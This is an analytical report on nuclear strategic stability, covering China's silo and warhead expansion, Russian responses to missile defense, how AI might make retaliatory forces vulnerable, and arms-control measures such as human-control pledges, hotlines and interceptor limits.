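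The US Defense Department expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China would have to add about 95 a year to reach that number from 620, twice its average since 2019, and the department says production slowed in 2024. Earlier American forecasts were too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, when the Defense Department's count was in the low 200s. The department has also stopped repeating a forecast of 1,500 by 2035. Even 1,500 warheads would be about 40 percent of today's American stockpile.

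Silos can help a country that fears a disarming strike because, like the American ones, they would use up many of the attacker's weapons. The new silos are about 3 kilometers apart, so an attacker would probably have to target each one separately. Aiming two warheads at each of the 320 silos would take 640, nearly half of the 1,370 that the United States has deployed on land-based and submarine missiles. An attacker that could not tell which silos were empty would have to target the empty ones too.

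China could also fire the missiles before the attack arrives. In December 2024, Chinese forces launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training center. The Defense Department thinks China very likely intends to use its loaded silos and new warning satellites for launch on warning. In a 2021 exercise described by Kristensen and colleagues, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. Its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. It is unclear from the published account whether the unit had nuclear or conventional missiles.

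Kristensen and colleagues do not think this proves a change in policy, because China might want to disperse its forces and fire quickly in a crisis without firing on warning. The Pentagon's estimate of more than 100 loaded silos is also hard to check. Korda could not find enough evidence for it in commercial satellite images, according to *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (2026), though the Pentagon may have used spies or intercepted messages. However good its satellites are, China could not fire its missiles in response to a surprise attack unless they already carried warheads.

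### Three explanations

Zhang thinks China is expanding its nuclear forces mainly because it fears they would not survive an attack. In the 1980s China built a force to retaliate against the Soviet Union, then stopped expanding it once it could hit Soviet cities. That force could do little to the United States, which was then almost an ally. After 2011 Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary, and they decided on the scale of the new force during military reforms in 2015 and 2016. On this account, how far China expands its forces will depend heavily on the missile defenses and counterforce weapons the United States builds.

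China's stated policy allows its nuclear arsenal to grow. The Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* explains that China's promise of a "lean and effective" arsenal has always meant enough weapons to retaliate rather than a fixed number, and that the number needed rises as an enemy's counterforce weapons improve.

A second explanation is that China is preparing for a war over Taiwan. *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Hiim, Fravel and Trøan, 2023) finds that Chinese experts increasingly fear limited American nuclear use in a conventional war, because the regional balance has shifted and the United States has developed lower-yield weapons. The Pentagon thinks China also wants its nuclear forces to discourage outsiders from joining such a war. In his analysis in *U.S. Department of Defense/War Annual Reports to Congress on China’s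 Military Power*, Erickson (2025) notes that the Pentagon links nuclear modernization to China's goal of being able, by the end of 2027, to win a war over Taiwan.

The third explanation is political ambition. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a split between experts who think China is responding to new military threats and those who think it wants to change the international order. Some American officials believe China is seeking parity with the United States.

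Fear for the survival of its nuclear forces best explains China's silos and warning sensors. The silo fields are deep inside the country, beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, which makes sense if China fears those missiles. This fear is a weaker explanation for the warheads of less than 10 kilotons that the Pentagon thinks China is probably developing, since those would be more useful in a limited war. The motives can also overlap, because a country that wanted to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan would first need an arsenal that the United States could not destroy.

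### How much does AI have to do with it?

AI probably did not cause China's build-up. If Zhang is right, China's leaders had decided how large it would be by 2016, before AI had shown much ability to find launchers or submarines. Missile defense mattered more. Zhao and Stefanovich write in *Missile Defense and the Strategic Relationship* (2023) that China considers missile defense a greater potential threat to its deterrent than any other American capability.

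Chinese experts nevertheless wrote about AI soon afterward. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, examined 58 Chinese journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by military officers, defense engineers and academics. These experts expected AI to improve the detection and targeting of military forces and to undermine strategic stability, but also worried that an enemy could trick China's own systems.

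More recent Chinese writing is divided over the danger from AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* reports that some analysts think American plans for AI in nuclear command, control and communications threaten China's ability to retaliate. Part of that threat may not exist yet, since Scharre and Depp found in 2026 that AI in nuclear operations was a low priority at the Pentagon. Other Chinese experts disagree about how much AI-assisted conventional weapons would endanger China's nuclear forces.

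The Jamestown Foundation also points out that moving toward launch on warning gives China more reason to use AI to process its warning data. Fear of American counterforce could therefore lead China to rely on AI even if AI had nothing to do with that fear.

AI could have a larger effect on what China builds next. FPRI notes that a state can offset better tracking of its mobile missiles by building more of them. If 20 percent of China's 132 intercontinental launchers survived an attack, it would have about 26 left. If better tracking cut the survival rate to 10 percent, China would need 264 launchers to keep the same number. American analysts would see that China's force had doubled, even if China were only trying to maintain its ability to retaliate.

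### Russia and missile defense

Russia's reaction to American missile defense has been slower and more varied. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had strictly limited both countries' defenses. Russia responded the next day by abandoning START II, which had not taken effect and would have banned multiple warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles. Russia could therefore keep missiles like the RS-20V, despite the pressure they create to fire early.

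Russia put more of its effort into weapons that could get around a missile defense, rather than rushing to build more warheads. In 2010 it signed New START, which limited its deployed strategic forces. In March 2018 President Putin presented several of these weapons, including the Avangard hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo, as an answer to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

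Existing American interceptors are too few to explain these weapons. Russia has about 1,596 warheads on land-based and submarine missiles. If a first strike destroyed 95 percent of them, about 80 would be left. The 44 American interceptors would stop about 24 of those, and more than 50 would get through. Russia's concern makes more sense if it expects American defenses to become much larger, as they might under Golden Dome. Politics may also have played a part, since Putin gave the speech less than three weeks before a presidential election.

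Poseidon shows how fear for one kind of weapon can lead a state to adopt another that is harder to control. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz explains that Poseidon has no crew and could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years. Nobody would be aboard to notice a fault or question an order. Outside experts disagree about how close it is to deployment.

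### The RAND workshops

In 2017 Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND brought together specialists in nuclear weapons, AI and government to discuss how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. Their 2018 paper, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, concluded that AI could be destabilizing without controlling a weapon. If a state believed its opponent's AI could find its launchers and submarines, it might take dangerous steps to protect its ability to retaliate, even if the belief was wrong.

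Some participants doubted that AI would ever be good enough for such difficult work. Others thought it would be dangerous in nuclear war however good it became, and a third group worried mainly that an enemy could deceive it. Geist and Lohn also thought AI might make war less likely if it gave leaders better intelligence and fewer reasons to misjudge each other.

The workshops collected expert opinion, so they cannot show how states behave, and they predate the recent advances in AI. Chinese concern about American AI in NC3 fits their main conclusion, but Chinese experts disagree among themselves, which suggests that a state may not settle on one belief about its vulnerability.

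### Do insecure states take more risks with AI?

Horowitz predicts that the less confident a state is that it could retaliate, the more willing it will be to accept unreliable AI in return for a system that reacts quickly or keeps working after its leaders are dead. A state that expects to lose most of its weapons has more to gain from such a system.

Horowitz argues that people often overestimate a new technology at first, then distrust it even after it has improved, and finally learn what it can do. In the American Civil War, for example, Union generals stuck with muzzle-loading rifles although better repeating rifles were available. With nuclear weapons, the early period of overconfidence is the most dangerous. A state with secure submarines can wait for it to pass, but one that fears for its retaliatory forces may feel it has to use AI before anyone understands its faults.

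The known cases fit this prediction only partly:

- **United States.** It has submarines that are very hard to find, and it chose not to make its new B-21 bomber an uncrewed nuclear aircraft.
- **North Korea.** It has a small arsenal and a 2022 law that calls for automatic nuclear retaliation if an attack endangers its command system. The law does not mention AI, and officers could carry out such a plan themselves.
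- **Russia.** It has one of the two largest arsenals but has shown the most interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Horowitz attributes this to its weakness in conventional forces, which makes it rely more on nuclear ones.
- **China.** It has good reason to doubt that its silos would survive, but it agreed with the United States in 2024 that people should control nuclear weapons. Richter and Tom think it is unlikely to use automated retaliation.

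China's behavior may reflect its leaders' desire for control. The Arms Control Association points out that China's leaders have long kept nuclear decisions at the top, even when this made their forces somewhat less likely to survive an attack. Horowitz expects autocratic leaders who distrust their officers to find automation more attractive, because fewer people could disobey an order. In China, the same distrust may instead have led leaders to keep warheads in storage. With so few nuclear states, it is hard to separate the effect of insecurity from the effects of politics and weak conventional forces.

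Horowitz also describes how an insecure state's use of AI might make war less likely. Uncrewed submarines or aircraft could stay away from their bases for months, so more of a small arsenal might survive a surprise attack. That would give the state's leaders less reason to fire early, as long as they could keep control of the weapons.

### Is the belief enough to cause a war?

States have spent heavily and changed how they would use their weapons merely because they believed their forces were vulnerable. Beliefs about AI itself could be more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* warns that states might start a preventive war if they thought, even wrongly, that a rival's AI would give it lasting control over them.

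The historical record is more reassuring. China lived for decades with a nuclear force that could hardly reach the United States. The Soviet Union learned that the US Navy could follow its missile submarines and responded by building quieter ones, keeping them near home and deploying mobile missiles on land. In 1983, when Soviet leaders were especially afraid of a surprise attack, they put some aircraft in Eastern Europe on alert during a NATO exercise but did not attack.

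Some of these responses probably made war less likely. In the threshold model, a state that protects its weapons raises F for its enemy, so the enemy has less to gain from striking first. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger arsenal could also make China's leaders less worried about losing it and less likely to overreact. Launch on warning is more dangerous because a false alarm could trigger a launch.

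Most of this evidence comes from peacetime, when states had years to adapt. There have been too few severe crises to show that frightened leaders will always hold back. Even ten such crises without a nuclear strike would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a chance of a strike of up to about 26 percent in each crisis.

AI could also leave states less time for the safer responses, such as building silos or submarines. China began its silo fields in 2020 and has probably loaded only about a third of the silos. If a rival needed only a few months to train software to find mobile launchers, China could not build new submarines that quickly. It could instead put warheads on its missiles, send its launchers out of their garrisons or prepare to fire on warning, but an opponent might take any of these steps as a sign that China was about to attack.

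## Which measures would keep retaliation secure?

A state can best secure its retaliation through measures it takes alone, such as building quieter submarines or keeping its warning channels separate, because these don't depend on a rival's honesty. Agreements could also limit the interceptors and satellites that a rival fears. But the United States and Russia have had no treaty limiting their nuclear forces since February 2026, and the side with better technology often has little reason to limit it.

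### Promises of human control

The most common safeguard against a mistaken launch is a promise that people will stay in control. Governments have worded it in different ways.

| Source of the promise | What people must control |
|---|---|
| US nuclear policy review, 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| France and Britain | Actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" |
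| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | Whole NC3 systems, with or without AI |

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is a non-binding resolution that Mexico proposed. It demands human control and oversight, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

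The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The committee vote a month earlier was 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The eight opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina and Burundi (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), every nuclear-weapon state, including China, opposed the resolution or abstained.

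Three of the states that opposed the nuclear resolution had already promised human control. Klare quotes an American objection to "a global governance regime," but that objection concerned a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 to 5, according to the United Nations. Opponents of the nuclear resolution may have objected to its wording. It covers the whole command network and describes disarmament as the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use, a claim that states relying on deterrence are unlikely to endorse.

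The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026. On December 4, 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the parties' conference.

### What "human control" leaves open

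In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls the principle of human control necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions or on how to hold each other to it. A president who orders a launch after reading a one-page AI assessment has kept control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons," even if the assessment is wrong and nobody has time to check it.

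Suppose an AI system produces a convincing false report of an attack in one crisis out of 100. If officers catch 90 percent of these reports, a false one reaches the president in one crisis out of 1,000. If automation bias means they catch only 10 percent, one reaches the president in nine out of 1,000, although both cases satisfy the same promise of human control.

The American, French and British wording is broader because it includes actions that inform a decision, but each government decides which of those are critical. A program that counts launchers in satellite pictures may belong to an intelligence agency and have no link to NC3. But if its count wrongly convinced a leader that an attack was likely, the leader would find a false alarm from a warning satellite much more believable. NTI makes a similar point about AI in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, which can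 all affect how leaders interpret a warning.

A more useful definition would specify what officers must be able to do. They might have to see each sensor's report separately, learn what data the program discarded, and call the sensor site before advising the president. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards. Kimball suggests automated "firebreaks" to block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation, independent audits, and regular reports on the AI tools that nuclear forces use.

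Rivals could hardly verify such rules, since a state could demonstrate a careful procedure to visitors and change the software the next day. But even the stronger side has a reason to follow the rules, because they protect it from its own mistakes.

### Reviews, separate sensors and hotlines

A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic study of how nuclear weapons and related systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. NTI wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct one that takes AI into account. It warns that past reviews assumed engineers could test systems adequately and that those systems would then behave largely as designed, which may not be true of AI.

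Reviewers could also check whether two warning channels are independent by feeding the same misleading scenarios into the infrared and radar software and recording how often both make the same mistake. Even a few shared errors would make an alarm confirmed by both channels much less believable. Keeping the channels separate costs money, because each needs its own software and training data, but it doesn't require anyone else's consent.

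The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes a discussion among more than 60 specialists. Its policy options include special testing for nuclear-related AI and starting with lower-risk uses such as maintenance. It also warns of "function creep," in which a tool approved for one job is gradually used for more sensitive ones.

A hotline lets leaders ask each other about an alarm before acting on it. Washington and Moscow have had one since 1963. A simple denial is weak evidence, since an attacker would also deny attacking. A useful message would include something the other side can check, such as the launch site and planned path of a research rocket. Under a 1988 agreement, the two countries notify each other at least 24 hours before launching long-range ballistic missiles. Each can later use radar to check whether the notice was accurate,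 and neither has to give up any weapons.

In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build a center in Moscow where their officers would share warning data, but it never opened. The center could have given each side another source to check during a false alarm. Engineers have since proposed more robust crisis links, including one called CATALINK.

One participant in the Federation of American Scientists discussion argued that slow communication through human channels can calm a crisis. This conflicts with the Pentagon's drive for faster decisions.

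### Protecting forces without an agreement

Decoys can protect launchers by using up an attacker's warheads. Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and the attacker needs eight warheads for each moving vehicle. The 970 warheads on American submarines could cover about 121 vehicles, enough to destroy all 100 launchers if the attacker could find them. If the country added 400 decoys that the attacker could not tell from launchers, those warheads would cover only 24 percent of the vehicles, and about 76 launchers would survive on average. Decoys complicate arms control, since inspectors have to count the real launchers without revealing which vehicles are fake.

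Keeping more launchers outside their garrisons in peacetime helps against a surprise attack. Suppose an attacker destroys every launcher in a garrison and 80 percent of those outside. A state that keeps ten of its 100 launchers outside has two left, while one that keeps 30 outside has six. Regular patrols may also alarm a rival less than a sudden departure in a crisis. But they wear out crews and vehicles, and they give the rival more chances to learn the launchers' hiding places. China's patrols would add to its ability to retaliate only if its leaders also let warheads out of central storage.

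In the sonar equation, each decibel of quieting cancels one decibel of improvement from AI. If sound spreads spherically, making a submarine 10 decibels quieter would cut the range at which it can be detected to about a third. Designing and building a new class of submarine can take more than a decade, so quieting is a poor response to software that improves every few months. A quieter submarine could also approach a rival's coast undetected and leave less warning time, so the rival may not regard it as purely defensive.

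Stronger communications are easier to justify as a stabilizing measure, because they make it safer to wait. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 90 percent chance of blocking each of five channels had a 59 percent chance of blocking them all. Adding two similar channels would reduce that chance to 48 percent. Hardening the original five instead, so that the attacker had a 70 percent chance of blocking each, would reduce it to 17 percent.

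### Limits that need a rival's consent

A treaty could make mobile launchers harder to track by capping the number of radar satellites, which other countries could count in orbit. In MacDonald's model, following launchers continuously required at least 50 satellites. But a cap would have to include commercial satellites, and no outsider could check how well a program analyzed the satellites' pictures. The United States also uses satellites for strategic warning, conventional war and monitoring treaties, so it has little reason to accept a low cap. A ban on surveillance drones near launcher bases would be narrower, but American planners would give up coverage that satellites cannot replace.

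**Submarine hunting.** States could promise to keep attack submarines out of each other's missile submarine patrol areas. Checking compliance would be difficult because attack submarines also depend on staying hidden. A state that detected one there would have to reveal something about its sensors to prove the violation.

The United States would give up more than it gained, since its missile submarines are already hard to find in the open ocean and it wants access to waters near China in a war over Taiwan. But agreeing to stay away would free attack submarines for other work and reduce the danger of sinking a nuclear-armed submarine during a conventional war. In Stefanick's example, hunting five missile submarines occupies ten attack submarines, a fifth of the American attack submarine force in 2022.

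Limits on missile interceptors have the best precedent. After a 1974 amendment, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 100 interceptors each, all at one site. Countries could monitor such limits because satellites can photograph silos on the ground, and thousands of interceptors in orbit would be hard to hide.

A cap of 100 interceptors would affect Russia and China very differently. If each interceptor had a 55 percent chance of success and 80 Russian warheads survived a first strike, about 31 would get through. If China had 26 missiles left with one warhead each, only about one would get through. AI could also weaken a cap without changing anything inspectors count. If better software raised the success rate from 55 to 80 percent, today's 44 interceptors would stop about 35 of 50 warheads instead of 24.

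The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and wants protection from smaller nuclear states, so it is unlikely to accept a very low cap on interceptors. It might find a ban on interceptors in space more attractive. By the Congressional Budget Office's estimates, leaving space-based interceptors out of a national missile defense system would save about $750 billion over 20 years. Washington could also ask for limits on Chinese or Russian missiles in return.

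**Warning satellites.** Both sides gain if their warning satellites keep working in a crisis, so protecting them is the most promising subject for a new agreement. The two sides could agree to keep other satellites at least 100 kilometers from the warning satellites. A satellite approaching at 10 meters per second would need almost three hours to cross that distance, and telescopes could detect the violation. The rule would not stop jamming, cyberattacks or missiles launched from the ground.

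The United States depends heavily on satellites, so it has a strong reason to agree not to attack them. In 2022 it promised not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. But warning satellites can also guide missile defenses, which gives China and Russia a military reason to attack them. Restraint may also not last in a war. Kimball writes that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan.

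### Can inspectors check AI?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. An AI program has no comparable physical signature, and methods for studying a model's internal workings are not yet reliable enough to convince every expert.

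Inspectors might check the chips instead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a secure processor to each advanced AI chip to verify how its owner uses it. An international body would oversee production and test a sample of the chips. If it tested one chip in every 1,000, it would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one compromised chip if there were 1,000 of them, but only about a 10 percent chance if there were 100.

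Verifying compliance through AI chips suits limits on training the largest models, because that training takes huge numbers of chips. It would do less to prevent a state from running a program that finds launchers because, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, a few compromised chips could be enough to break rules on how states use AI. The countries with the best chips would also have to accept foreign oversight of an industry they consider vital.

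### What remains of arms control

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and barred them from interfering with the satellites they used to check compliance. Both obligations ended with the treaty. The hotline, the 1988 notification agreement and a 1971 agreement have no expiry date. The 1971 agreement requires each country to notify the other if it detects signs of interference with its missile warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. These agreements address mistakes but do not limit either arsenal. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but allows interceptors that destroy missiles by ramming them.

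The Trump administration promised a "new era" of arms control that would include more countries. By September, according to Kimball, it had failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China. In November the Arms Control Association reported that the nuclear-weapon states were consulting while President Trump talked about denuclearization. In December the association published *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), whose title reflects doubts about where this would lead.

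A treaty including China would need a new formula. An equal limit of 1,550 deployed warheads would let China deploy all 620 of its warheads and build more than 900 others. A freeze at present levels would preserve an American advantage that China is unlikely to accept.

### The military case against restraint

Supporters of damage limitation argue that a government must plan for what happens if deterrence fails. If a rival still had 200 warheads to fire, destroying half of them could save the people living near 100 targets. A treaty against tracking launchers or building interceptors would remove that protection before a war without replacing it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the United States is moving toward accepting limited nuclear war in its planning. Commanders preparing for such a war would have more use for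 ways to find an opponent's unfired weapons.

Military planners also worry that one side could cheat by secretly improving its software, gaining an advantage while the other kept its promises. Militaries need the same drones, satellites and attack submarines for conventional wars, which are much more likely than a nuclear one.

The case for damage limitation is weaker because the rival can respond by building more warheads. Suppose it expects an attack to destroy half of its 200 warheads and builds another 200 to compensate. If the attack does destroy half, 200 warheads arrive instead of the 100 that would have arrived without the build-up. If the attack fails, all 400 arrive. The policy still reduces damage if the rival cannot afford the extra weapons, or would have built them anyway.

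The case for restraint toward China therefore depends partly on why China is expanding its arsenal. If Zhang is right about China's motives, American restraint could reduce the number of warheads the United States eventually faces. If not, Washington would have more reason to demand limits on Chinese weapons in return.
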